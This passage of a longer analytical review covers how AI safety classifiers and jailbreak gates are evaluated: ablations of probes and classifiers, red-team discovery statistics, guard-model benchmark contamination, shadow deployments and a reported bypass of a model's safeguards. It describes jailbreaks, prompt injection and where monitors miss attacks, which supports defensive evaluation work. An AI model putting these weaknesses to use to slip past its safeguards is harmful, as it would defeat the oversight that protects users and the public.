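Several things changed at each step in the comparison of four whole systems, so it isn't an ablation. But Cunningham and colleagues also tested the parts separately on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had sought help with weapons. None of these red-teamers' exchanges had been used to train the classifiers. They set every system's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, and counted an attack as stopped if the system flagged it at any point in the answer.

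The first ablations removed parts of the probe's training. Each training label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it. A harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same words, so ordinary training would push the probe towards uncertainty about both. The researchers made two changes:

- They averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word couldn't trigger a refusal.
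- They gave more weight in training to the places where the probe was most confident of harm. This teaches it to wait for harmful content, and penalises confident false alarms heavily.

The probe with neither change let the most attacks through. Each change helped on its own, and the two together worked best. Using all the model's layers also worked better than using a few, and cut the attack success rate to about 1.4%.

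The researchers then compared the probe with two separate classifiers, one small and one extra-small. The probe stopped more attacks than the extra-small classifier and nearly as many as the small one. Combining the probe with the small classifier worked much better than using either alone, while combining the two classifiers improved results only modestly.

To explain this, the researchers measured how similarly each pair ranked the exchanges from least to most suspicious. The probe's ranking agreed less with the small classifier's than the two classifiers' rankings did with each other. In its summary, Anthropic calls the probe and classifier complementary. Low correlation alone doesn't show this, since random scores would also correlate poorly with the classifier's. But the probe also stopped attacks well by itself, and the two together beat either one alone at the same refusal rate on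 WildChat, which makes the explanation convincing.

Why the probe makes different errors is less clear. The probe read the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, while the separate classifiers were smaller models, so part of the benefit may come from the more capable model rather than from the probe. The attacks may also have favoured the probe. If the red-teamers were trying to get past separate classifiers, as in the earlier trials, they had adapted their attacks to those classifiers and not to a probe.

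Although the probe and the separate classifiers had the same refusal rate on WildChat, the probe flagged more benign scientific requests. An overall rate barely shows this difference, so a fuller ablation would also compare the systems at an equal false positive rate on science questions.

The researchers chose the weights for each combination to minimise successful attacks on the same exchanges they used to report the results, which makes the combinations look somewhat better than they would on new attacks. Kramár and colleagues show how the same problem can arise when choosing a probe's random starting point. They trained each probe from 100 starting points and used validation data to pick one. The best starting point on the test data was often much better than the one they had picked, so using the test data to choose would have overstated the probe's performance.

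The problem is probably small for the combination of probe and classifier, because the researchers tuned only one number for each pair and equal weights did nearly as well as the best ones. They could have checked this by choosing the weights on half of the red-teamers' exchanges and reporting results on the other half.

### What else changed between the systems

The human tests are harder to interpret because other conditions changed along with the gates. The protected model changed twice. Before testing the two-stage cascade, the researchers also replaced four of the eight questions and revised the rewards, and they kept these changes for the final system.

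The changes could have pushed the results either way. The maximum reward rose to $35,000, and red-teamers received sample questions with the grading criteria, which should have made them more effective. But the researchers paid less for attacks that worked on only some of the questions, so red-teamers may have reported fewer attacks that got answers to six or seven of the eight questions, which also count as serious. Access also stopped using up credits. If red-teamers sent more queries as a result, the discovery rate would fall even if the gate was no harder to break.

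Cunningham and colleagues defend changing the protected model by citing Sharma and colleagues (2025), which they take to show that the classifiers matter most to the whole system's resistance to attack. That argument is reasonable for models with similar training, but it doesn't cover the new questions or rewards. Cunningham and colleagues use the discovery rate as their main measure because the systems received very different amounts of testing. This is fairer than comparing the raw counts of 13 and 1, but it still assumes that queries in the different programmes were equally likely to find a weakness.

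The final system's refusal rate of 0.05% is about 32% lower than the 0.073% of live traffic that the researchers' own version of the older design refused. Anthropic's summary reports an 87% drop because it compares the 0.05% with a figure of 0.38% for the original classifiers. That figure came from a different test and was an increase in the refusal rate rather than the rate itself.

The final system also refuses more requests than the cascade before it, 500 per million compared with 360, so its lower discovery rate may be partly due to a stricter threshold. The two refusal rates were probably measured on live traffic from different periods, so the difference between them could partly reflect what people were asking at the time. To separate these explanations, the researchers would need to run both systems on the same traffic and set them to refuse equally often.

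### Comparing two small counts

Red-teamers found very few serious attacks on the newer systems, so luck might explain the difference even if the conditions had been identical. If two systems are equally hard to break, every query is equally likely to find a serious attack, so a system that received a quarter of the queries should account for about a quarter of the attacks found.

Przyborowski and Wilenski published a test based on this idea in 1940. It treats the total number of discoveries as fixed and examines how they divide between the systems. The total can be fixed because it carries no information about the ratio of the two rates, as *Evaluation of three methods for calculating statistical significance* explains. In *exactci*, a guide to statistical software, Fay (2026) recommends an exact test of this kind when counts are low.

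Suppose the new system has k₁ discoveries in n₁ queries, the old one has k₂ in n₂, and k is the total of k₁ and k₂. The new system's share of the queries is s = n₁ ÷ (n₁ + n₂). *Bayesian index of superiority and the p-value of the conditional test* (2016) gives the one-sided p-value, which is the chance that the new system would have k₁ discoveries or fewer if the true rates were equal:

p = the sum, for r from 0 to k₁, of C(k, r) × s^r × (1 − s)^(k − r)

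C(k, r) is the number of ways to choose r discoveries out of k.

The exchange classifier and the older pair had 15 discoveries between them. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, so s is 0.2454. The chance that it would have at most two of the 15 discoveries is:

| Discoveries | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7546^15 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 15 × 0.2454 × 0.7546^14 | 0.071 |
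| 2 | 105 × 0.2454² × 0.7546^13 | 0.163 |
| Total | | 0.249 |

For the final system, s is 198 ÷ 893, or 0.2217, and there were 14 discoveries in all. The chance that it would have none of them is 0.7783^14, or 0.030, and the chance that it would have exactly one is 14 × 0.2217 × 0.7783^13, or 0.119. The p-value is the sum of these, about 0.15.

| System | Serious attacks found | Expected at the older pair's rate | One-sided p-value |
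|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 4.2 | 0.25 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 10.6 | 0.11 |
| Final system | 1 | 3.7 | 0.15 |

None of these results is significant at the usual 5% level. The exact test is somewhat conservative, but the mid-p version still gives p-values of 0.17 for the exchange classifier and 0.09 for the final system. The final system's measured discovery rate is about a quarter of the older pair's, but at 95% confidence the data rule out only rates above about 1.5 times the older pair's.

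The evidence is stronger for the newer designs as a group. All three read answers together with requests, and red-teamers found eight serious attacks on them in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the two older ones. The p-value is about 0.045, but this is only suggestive because the grouping came after the results were known and the questions had changed. The test also treats discoveries as independent. If one person found several of the 13 attacks by varying a single idea, the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies.

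More testing could have settled the question. If the final system had also received 695,000 queries and its discovery rate had stayed the same, red-teamers would have found three or four serious attacks. Comparing that with the older pair's 13 would have given a p-value of roughly 0.01 to 0.02.

### Discovery time and universal attacks

Cunningham and colleagues also cite how long attacks took to find and how many questions they got answered. Four attacks on the older pair got answers to all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours to find. One attack on the exchange classifier did the same, but it took 100 hours to find. Red-teamers in the bounty programme found no such attack on the cascade or the final system, although outside experts found some on the cascade.

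This pattern fits the claim that the gates improved, but it rests on even fewer attacks. If the older pair and the final system were equally vulnerable to universal attacks, there would still be about a 37% chance that all four were against the older pair, because it received most of the queries.

The researchers say that the final system had the longest minimum discovery time, at 30 hours. This comparison favours a system with few discoveries. Even if discovery times on two systems followed the same pattern, the shortest of 13 times on one would be below a single time on the other in 13 cases out of 14. The final system had only one discovery, so its average was also 30 hours, slightly shorter than the cascade's 33 hours. The researchers acknowledge that these measures depend more on the amount of testing than the discovery rate does.

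The final system probably resists attack at least as well as the older pair and costs far less to run, which is a good reason to prefer it. There is much weaker evidence that it is harder to break than the exchange classifier or the cascade.

### Before retiring the old component

A new component can be better overall and still miss attacks that the old one stopped. Meta's guide *Llama Prompt Guard 2* recommends the second generation of Prompt Guard, a classifier that detects jailbreaks and prompt injection, as a "drop-in replacement" for the original in all uses. But the guide also says that the new models no longer have a separate label for injection and mark text only as benign or malicious. A developer whose software handled injected instructions differently from jailbreaks would have to change that software, even if the new classifier detected more attacks in total.

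Before retiring a legacy component, the developer should list the attacks that only it caught. In the invented example at the start of this section, only the new component catches 110 of the attacks, and only the legacy one catches another 60. McNemar's test would strongly favour the new component, but it can't show whether the 60 have anything in common. An attacker may gain little from the change if they are scattered across many topics and methods, but if 55 of them use the same method, retiring the legacy component could give attackers a method that works reliably.

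The developer could then keep the old component for that kind of attack, or train the new one to recognise it. After training, the developer would need to test the new component on fresh attacks of the same kind, since it may have learned to recognise only the original 55.

Developers often collect attacks that got past the gate they were using. The legacy component will catch few of these, because they were collected after getting past it. A test on that collection could make the component look useless even if it stops many cruder attacks every day. The test should therefore include old attacks that the gate stopped, along with new attempts by red-teamers who know that the legacy component is gone.

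If the legacy component catches nothing that the new one misses in 1,000 varied attacks, it could still be the only protection against up to about 0.3% of attacks like those in the test, by the rule of three. Whether to keep it depends on how much harm those attacks could do and what it costs to run.

The developer should also repeat the test on the full system after removing the old component, because removing a part can easily introduce a software error. For some time afterwards, the old component can keep running on live traffic without blocking anything, so that staff can examine the requests that only it would have stopped.

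## Why is one test suite not enough?

A new gate can beat the old one on a test suite and still do worse in use. The developer may have trained or tuned it on the suite's prompts, and no suite covers everything that users and attackers will send. The clearest evidence is a study that tested the same gates on public and new prompts, although its headline figure exaggerates the problem for some gates.

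### Ten guard models on public and new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten openly available guard models on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public collections, including JailbreakBench and a set of jailbreaks that people had shared online, and 145 were new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but got only 33.8% of the new ones right. Eight other guards also did worse on the new prompts. (The paper says that all ten did, but its table leaves one out.)

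Accuracy depends on the mix of harmful and benign prompts, which differs between the two sets. About 62% of the public prompts are harmful (800 of 1,300), compared with 93% of the new ones (135 of 145). A gate that let everything through would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones. Its accuracy would fall by nearly 32 points even though it treated every prompt the same way.

Llama Guard 3 8B is close to being such a gate. Across all the prompts, it correctly allowed 97.3% of the benign ones and caught 21.8% of the harmful ones. If both rates had been the same on public and new prompts, the change in the mix of benign and harmful prompts would alone have lowered its accuracy from 50.8% to 27.0%. Its measured accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, so the change in mix explains nearly all of the fall. For Qwen3Guard, the same calculation predicts a fall from 85.5% to 82.6%, which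 is very different from the measured fall.

The paper's figures also give a rough estimate of how many harmful prompts each guard caught in each set. The estimates below assume that each guard handled benign prompts equally well in both sets. Only ten of the new prompts are benign, so correcting this assumption if it is wrong could raise the last column by about seven points at most.

| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Estimated detection, public | Estimated detection, new |
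|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

With the mixture held fixed, Llama Guard's 26-point drop shrinks to about three points of detection, while Qwen3Guard's detection still falls by about 61.

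Young argues that guards should be judged mainly on how well they generalise, and singles out Granite Guardian 3.2 5B because its accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. But a small drop does not make a guard good if its accuracy was low to begin with. On the new prompts it beat Granite Guardian 3.3 8B by about four prompts out of 145, well within the margin of error, and it got 34% of benign prompts wrong, compared with 12% for the other model. Many of its errors were apparently outputs with no readable verdict. A gate that blocked everything would have scored 93% on the new prompts, far above any of the guards.

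The paper's description of its data also contains an error. The rows of its source table add up to 610 benign prompts and 1,545 prompts overall, but the paper gives totals of 510 and 1,445. The calculations above use the smaller numbers, which match the paper's counts by category and nearly reproduce its overall results.

### What could explain the rest of the drop?

Qwen3Guard's fall is much too large to be chance. Young suspects the public prompts were in its training data but acknowledges that the study can't prove this. The new prompts may simply have been harder. Young wrote them for the study and says this may have favoured attacks that seemed likely to work.

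Some of the labels are also debatable. The paper's examples of prompts a guard should refuse include "What household chemicals should never be mixed together?" and a customer's plea for a refund after the deadline. A guard built to detect harmful content has good reason to allow both. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely (kappa 0.89), but their agreement doesn't show that the guards' own policies cover those prompts.

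Published prompts are not necessarily easy for guards to classify. Across all the guards, error rates were between 9% and 28% on JailbreakBench's harmful categories, but 57% on the jailbreaks shared online and 55% on another public collection. Any memorization of public prompts must therefore have varied widely between collections.

Young also varied the template, the standard instructions that each developer puts around a prompt for its guard model. Young ran five of the guards with seven templates on all 1,445 prompts. Qwen3Guard's accuracy stayed between 85.8% and 86.8%, while Google's ShieldGemma 2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. ShieldGemma did worst with a generic template, so a tester who used that template for every guard would have underrated it.

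In Young's study, Qwen3Guard was the most consistent of the five guards across templates but also had the largest drop. This counts against Young's suggestion that consistency across templates may be a sign that a guard will cope with new prompts. Changing the template tests whether a guard depends on its instructions, but the test prompts inside the template stayed the same, so the results give little evidence about different prompts.

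### When the test prompts are in the training data

A test suite is contaminated if its prompts, or close copies of them, are in a gate's training data. The gate may then get those prompts right because it has learned the answers. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) checked their own Russian and English guard model for this. Its training data overlapped with at least 27.1% of a Russian test of prompt injection, 21.3% of the prompts in the English suite Aegis-2.0 and 10.0% of the attacks in the suite S-Eval. They had tried to remove the Aegis-2.0 prompts before training.

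Removing the affected test items had a surprisingly small effect on the scores. Removing 199 exact copies from Aegis-2.0 left the guard's F1 at 0.823, and a much stricter filter lowered it only to 0.809. On S-Eval, removing the whole affected category lowered detection from 80.6% to 78.4%.

These checks probably understate the problem, because training on a prompt can also help a guard with similar prompts that remain in the test, and the search couldn't find translations. The English version of the prompt-injection test contains the same items as the Russian one, in translation, yet the search found an overlap of only 0.07%. The guard missed four of 4,417 attacks on the Russian version, but Oblakov and colleagues warn against treating that as an independent result because the guard had trained on part of the test.

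Some training sets show little overlap with test suites. *StepGuard* (2026) compared the meaning of test and training instructions for a guard that checks AI agents, and found that at least 99.7% of test examples had no near-duplicate in the training data. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) found no shared run of ten or more words between its training data and two agent-safety suites, but this check misses paraphrases.

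Outsiders can rarely run such checks, because developers often keep their training data private. Even a developer may not know what general text its base model was trained on. *Gate AI* (2026) says that popular prompt-injection datasets are "almost certainly" in that text for any modern detector built on a language model. It suggests testing on kinds of attack that appeared after the base model's training ended.

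### When developers tune on the test

A developer can overfit to a test suite without training on any of its prompts. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a gate, each of which would catch 80% of attacks in the long run, and tests them on the same 200 attacks. Some versions will score higher than others by luck. If their errors are independent, the best will score about 85% on average. A developer who publishes that score will overstate the gate's detection rate by about five points.

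Oblakov and colleagues disclose that three of their four internal test sets influenced which changes they kept, and that they didn't record how often they had used each one. They ran the fourth only once, after the guard was finished. The guard flagged 40 of the 71 safe replies in that set, or 56%, compared with 4.3% and 19.3% on two of the sets they had used during development.

The sample has only 71 replies, but the 95% interval runs from 45% to 67%, far above 4.3%. Tuning may not be the main cause of the difference, because the replies in the reserved set continue role-play that began with a jailbreak attempt and so look much more suspicious than ordinary safe replies. The researchers therefore don't treat the difference as a measure of overfitting. It does show that an operator whose users often write fiction would have been badly wrong to rely on the 4.3% figure.

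Using a test suite during development is often sensible. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes tracking false positives on a test in 17 languages and changing the training data when they rise. This probably improves the guard, but measuring the improvement requires a separate set of prompts that hasn't influenced the training data.

### When a gate learns the suite's style

Prompts in a suite often look alike, because the same people or the same model wrote them. A gate can learn to recognise that look instead of the harm. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on 18 datasets of attacks and benign text. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin instead held out one whole dataset at a time for testing, the AUC fell to 0.912. On three other models, it fell from at least 0.998 to between 0.829 and 0.920.

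The probe was less accurate on datasets held out of its training, but the size of the drop varied widely. On one dataset, its accuracy was 94.5% after training on other prompts from the same source and 69.1% when the whole dataset was held out. On another, the two figures were 97.9% and 96.7%.

Fomin trained a second classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only benign text, so a gate that recognised one of these could classify its prompts correctly without assessing their content. This explains at most part of the gap, which was also large on datasets that contained both. Removing 14 features that seemed to act as shortcuts barely changed the AUC, so Fomin doesn't claim that they caused the gap.

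Leaving a whole dataset out of training is a good test of whether a gate handles unfamiliar prompts, but only someone who can retrain the gate can run it. Fomin points out that this test doesn't measure resistance to adaptive attacks.

A gate called LR-Guard shows the same effect from another angle. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, trained three versions of it, with the same design but different data. These are their F1 scores:

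| Training data | Tested on AEGIS2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

Each of the three versions performs best on the test that matches its training data, so a developer could make any of them look best by publishing only that test's result.

The false positive rates vary even more. These are all for the version trained on WildGuardMix:

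| Suite | Benign prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| XSTest | 4.0% |
| ToxicChat | 5.3% |
| WildGuardMix | 6.1% |
| WildJailbreak | 9.1% |
| AEGIS2.0 | 40.1% |

This gate wrongly flags 4% or 40% of benign prompts, depending on the test suite. The lowest rate is on XSTest, so even a suite of hard prompts doesn't give an upper limit for other suites. AEGIS2.0 seems to be difficult for every version, since the one trained on it still flagged 16.5% of its benign prompts. But the much higher rate after training on WildGuardMix suggests that the two datasets also have different thresholds for what counts as unsafe. If so, an operator should first check which suite's labels are closest to its own policy.

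### Attacks, languages and conversations that the suite leaves out

Suites differ in which attacks they contain, and this can decide which gate looks better. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) notes that the standard prompt-injection datasets each cover a different part of the problem. Some contain attacks that a user types, for example, and others contain instructions hidden in a document. Fomin ran two of Meta's guards on several kinds of attack:

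| | Prompt Guard 2 | Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful requests detected | 36.7% | 97.4% |
| Jailbreaks detected | 48.5% | 28.9% |
| Injected instructions in documents detected | 37.3% | 27.4% |
| Attempts to extract hidden information detected | 100% | 15.2% |
| Benign prompts flagged | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Llama Guard would win easily on a suite of plainly harmful requests, and Prompt Guard 2 would win on the other three kinds. The winner changes because Meta built them for different jobs, but a reader who saw only one row wouldn't know that.

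The kind of text a gate has to judge also matters. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guard models on prompts, the reasoning some models write before answering, and the answers. They collected 1,993 prompts, with unsafe ones from S-Eval and safe ones from WildChat, and had four models respond to them. Three other models labelled each piece of text by majority vote, and people decided the label when none of the three could cite evidence for its verdict.

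The guards' average F1 was 75.8% on prompts, 66.3% on reasoning and 70.5% on answers. As in Young's study, the mix of safe and unsafe items may explain part of the higher score on prompts. About 57% of the prompts are unsafe, compared with 46% of the reasoning and 45% of the answers, and F1 tends to be higher when more items are unsafe. Reasoning and answers have nearly the same mix, so comparing those two is fairer and suggests that reasoning is harder to judge than answers.

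Rankings changed too. WildGuard beat a guard called Octopus on prompts (86.4% to 82.6%) but lost to it on reasoning (59.6% to 80.1%). Octopus may have had an unfair advantage, because Alibaba trained it on data from S-Eval. Even so, it came only eleventh of the 18 on prompts, another sign that familiar test material doesn't guarantee a high score.

The largest differences came from the type of attack. PolyGuard-8B had the best overall F1 on prompts, at 91.2%, but scored only 4.6% on one of the ten attack types, which was meant to test whether guards recognise a harmful request in disguise. The two ShieldGemma models scored 47.3% on the same prompts, probably because they flagged everything, as suggested by their identical scores on the prompts, the reasoning and the answers in this group. An attacker who knew about PolyGuard's weakness would use that type of attack every time, so its overall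 score would not show how well it protected against that attacker.

A gate has to be tested in each language it will handle, because testers can't apply a standard discount to its English score. *HaloGuard 1.0* warns that good results in English don't show that a guard works in other languages. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test for African languages, reports F1 scores of up to 98.56 for guards working in English and calls such results a "deceptive ceiling". But English isn't always the easiest case. Of the 18 guards Wu and colleagues tested, 17 had a higher F1 on Chinese prompts than on English ones. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) looked at models' own refusals in 61 configurations and found that 22 were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data.

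An attacker can spread a request over several messages that each look harmless, so *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) argues that a detector has to consider the whole dialogue. *MultiBreak* found that longer conversations exposed failures that single prompts didn't. According to *Conf-Guard* (2026), most safety classifiers judge one turn at a time and can't use earlier ones. Young's study used only single prompts, so even its new set doesn't test for this weakness.

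For false refusals, *Conf-Guard* counts the share of benign conversations that the gate halts, much as Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds by session.

### Suites that a useless gate can pass

Seven of the 19 test groups that Oblakov and colleagues used contained no benign prompts, so those groups couldn't expose a gate that flags everything. Their reserved set contained no benign prompts either.

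A nearly useless gate can get a high F1 score even on a suite with both harmful and benign prompts. Oblakov and colleagues compared 35 guards on the English part of a suite called XSafety, and four of them flagged at least 95% of benign prompts. Three of those four had the highest F1 scores of all 35 guards, at 71.7, 73.0 and 96.0, while the best of the other 31 scored 67.5. Their false positive rates would have shown the problem, but *Gate AI* found that developers of competing detectors publish this rate less often than any other common measure.

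A suite also stops being useful for comparison once most gates do nearly perfectly on it. Four of the guards that Oblakov and colleagues tested caught 99.0% of the prompts in SimpleSafetyTests, an attack-only suite. The same four were far apart elsewhere:

| Guard | SimpleSafetyTests (detection) | Russian attack prompts (detection) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard 0.6B | 99.0% | 90.6% | 53.0 |
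| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 99.0% | 92.6% | 54.9 |
| WildGuard 7B | 99.0% | 73.6% | 43.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 99.0% | 69.6% | 29.9 |

### Why keep using shared suites?

Shared test suites are quick to run. At a typical speed of 14.3 milliseconds per request, HiveTraceGuard-Pro could process all 77,640 requests its developers scored it on in about 20 minutes. No developer could repeat a human trial like the one for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers after every small change.

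They are also repeatable, as long as the software stays the same. When Oblakov and colleagues scored their three development sets again, all 18 summary figures matched to ten decimal places. But a second testing program gave the same guard a false positive rate of 2.6% instead of 4.3% on one set of replies.

A fixed test can catch regressions, where an update breaks an existing protection, even if the developer has trained on every prompt in the set. It can also reveal a simple mistake. An early version of HiveTraceGuard-Pro missed 67.5% of harmful requests in one kind of garbled text. Its developers found that they had garbled the training text slightly differently from the test text. After they corrected this and rebalanced the training data, the guard missed 12.5%.

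A developer can therefore run public suites as often as it likes, provided it keeps other prompts in reserve. Someone outside the team should write the reserved prompts, and the developer should record each use and replace them once they have influenced a decision. This takes more work than downloading a suite, and how much of it is necessary depends on what the developer wants to claim:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that falls short |
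|---|---|---|
| The gate rarely refuses ordinary users | A random sample of real requests, sent through the whole gate, with people checking what it flags. A claim of less than 0.05% needs about 6,000 benign requests with no refusals. | A low rate on XSTest, or an average that includes easy subjects such as school maths |
| It stops known attacks | Several fixed attack sets that cover the policy's topics, the users' languages and long conversations, with benign prompts on the same subjects and a check for overlap with the training data | A high score on one suite, especially one without benign prompts |
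| It resists new attacks | Skilled attackers who revise their attacks against this gate, with a record of their hours, queries and successes | A high score on any fixed set, even a new one |
| It beats the old gate | Both gates tested on the same fresh prompts at the same false positive rate, with a count of the prompts on which they disagree and a list of the attacks that only the old gate caught | Published scores from different suites, or a suite on which the developer tuned only the new gate |

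## What do gates in use show that tests do not?

A gate in use handles the requests people really send, which no test suite can fully reproduce. Those requests arrive without labels, so the operator can count how often the gate fires but has to work out separately how often it was right and what it missed.

### Trying a new gate on live traffic

In a shadow deployment, the operator runs a new gate on live traffic and records its decisions without acting on them. The old gate still protects the model, so the new gate's mistakes don't affect users.

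Suppose both gates score the same 1,000,000 exchanges. The old gate flags 700 and the new one 500, with 300 in common. Staff then read the 600 exchanges on which the gates disagree:

| | Exchanges | Benign | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the old gate flags | 400 | 380 | 20 |
| Only the new gate flags | 200 | 150 | 50 |

The new gate would make 230 fewer false refusals (380 − 150) and catch 30 more attacks (50 − 20). As in any paired test, staff can ignore the 999,400 exchanges on which the gates agree. They still don't know either gate's detection rate, because both may have missed other attacks.

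In a shadow deployment, the new gate can't check the rest of an answer that the old gate cuts off. Users also don't react to the new gate, because it isn't blocking anything yet. Harmless users don't rephrase the requests it would have refused, and attackers don't look for ways around it, so the number of extra catches might fall below 30 once it starts blocking.

In a staged release, the new gate makes real decisions, but at first only for a small share of users, ideally chosen at random. This shows how people respond to the gate, but a small group produces few flags. If the group sends 10,000 exchanges a day and the gate flags 0.05% of them, staff get about five flags a day. To distinguish that rate from one twice as high, they would need about 47,000 exchanges from each of two equal groups, or nearly five days of traffic.

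Operators also update some products before others. According to its help page, Anthropic updated one biology classifier on its own apps and developer platform on 6 August 2026, with the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow. Customers may have different needs on different platforms, so comparing platforms with and without the update would not isolate the classifier's effect. During the rollout, two people using the same model could have had different gates, so outside testers need to record the platform as well as the date.

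### What a flag rate leaves out

An operator can estimate the false positive rate by auditing a random sample of flags. At the flag rate of 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured, 1,000,000 exchanges produce 500 flags. If staff read 100 of these and judge 80 benign, about 400 of the 500 are false alarms, and the false positive rate is about 0.04%, with a 95% interval from 0.036% to 0.043%. If they judge only 10 benign, the false positive rate is about 0.005%, even though the flag rate is the same.

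Missed attacks are much harder to find, because they are scattered among the 999,500 exchanges that the gate let through. Suppose the gate caught 100 attacks and missed 50. Someone who read 1,000 unflagged exchanges at random would have a 5% chance of finding any of the 50. If they found none, the rule of three says there could still be up to about 3,000 misses, so the detection rate could be anywhere from 3% to 100%.

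Staff are more likely to find missed attacks if they read exchanges that scored just below the threshold, but this finds only the attacks that the gate nearly caught. They can also run a slower, more accurate model over stored traffic, though it may miss some of the same attacks.

Investigations reveal other misses. Anthropic's (2026) threat intelligence report describes people it observed misusing its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026. The report covers only the misuse that investigators found, so a longer list next year could mean more misuse or better investigators. The number of known jailbreaks also depends on how well people search for them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 risk assessment, observes that the UK AI Security Institute seems much better at finding jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels.

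User appeals mostly reveal false refusals, because wrongly refused users have a reason to complain and attackers who got through have a reason to keep quiet. Anthropic, for example, asks people to use a "Send feedback" option if its gate keeps blocking legitimate work. An operator that adjusted its gate only in response to appeals would keep loosening it. Operators also can't calculate a false refusal rate from appeals, because many users don't report mistakes and some complain about correct refusals.

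Operators can audit past traffic only if they store it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it began to require 30-day storage of all traffic on that model and others of similar capability. It said the data would help it find new kinds of attack, including those spread over many requests, and reduce false positives. The requirement is a drawback for customers with confidential data. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) lists data retention, price and safeguards among the subjects of customer feedback that the newer model addresses.

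### Queries, sessions and users

Some operators report live flag rates per query and others report them per session. If queries are flagged independently, a rate of 0.05% per query means that about 1% of 20-query sessions contain at least one flag, and that someone who sends 200 queries a week has a 9.5% chance of being flagged at least once that week.

Real queries are rarely independent, because someone who asks one question about viruses will probably ask several. In the most extreme case, the gate would flag all 20 queries in a few sessions and none in the rest, and only 0.05% of sessions would be affected. A gate that flags 0.05% of queries can therefore affect anywhere from 0.05% to 1% of sessions, so operators should publish the rates per query and per session.

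Fallback makes false alarms even harder to count. When Anthropic's apps automatically switch a conversation to a weaker model, it stays there unless the user switches back. A false alarm on the fifth of 20 queries can therefore affect 16 answers but count as one fallback. If the user switches back, the original request is still in the conversation and may trigger the gate again, so one mistake can be counted several times.

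A flag rate can also fall because the people the gate flags most often have left. Suppose biologists account for 20,000 of 1,000,000 sessions, and the gate flags 90% of their sessions and 0.5% of everyone else's. The overall rate is 2.3%. If half the biologists switch to another product, the rate falls to 1.4%, although the gate has not changed.

### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic changed the gate around Claude Fable 5 several times in 2026 and published an account of each change. It released the model on 9 June with classifiers that screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems and run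 critical infrastructure.

Anthropic reported that more than 95% of early sessions had no fallback. If sessions had 20 independent queries, a 5% rate per session would mean that about 0.26% of queries triggered one, five times the rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured. But Anthropic didn't say how long the sessions were. The 5% also counts all flags, including those on requests that the company meant to stop. And it is an average over people with very different needs, from a novelist who might never see a fallback to a biologist who would see them constantly.

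The launch announcement also described tests with attackers. Participants in an outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief early test. An outside partner sent single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, some of them disguised with one of 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. These results are encouraging, but they don't measure the share of real attacks that the gate catches in use.

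### A suspension and a new classifier

On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on both models. Anthropic had to cut off foreign nationals but couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

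Anthropic then tested other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. The company regards the bypass as minor because it gave access only to routine defensive work that the gate blocked as a precaution. The gate let through work that its policy said to block, but an attacker would have gained very little from it.

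A count of misses would treat this bypass the same as one that helped someone attack a power grid. Anthropic has begun drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed criteria are how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily they could find it.

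Anthropic also trained a new classifier to block the technique that Amazon had reported, and restored Fable 5 on 1 July. The classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. This rate covers a single attack that the developers had studied, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier blocks other attacks.

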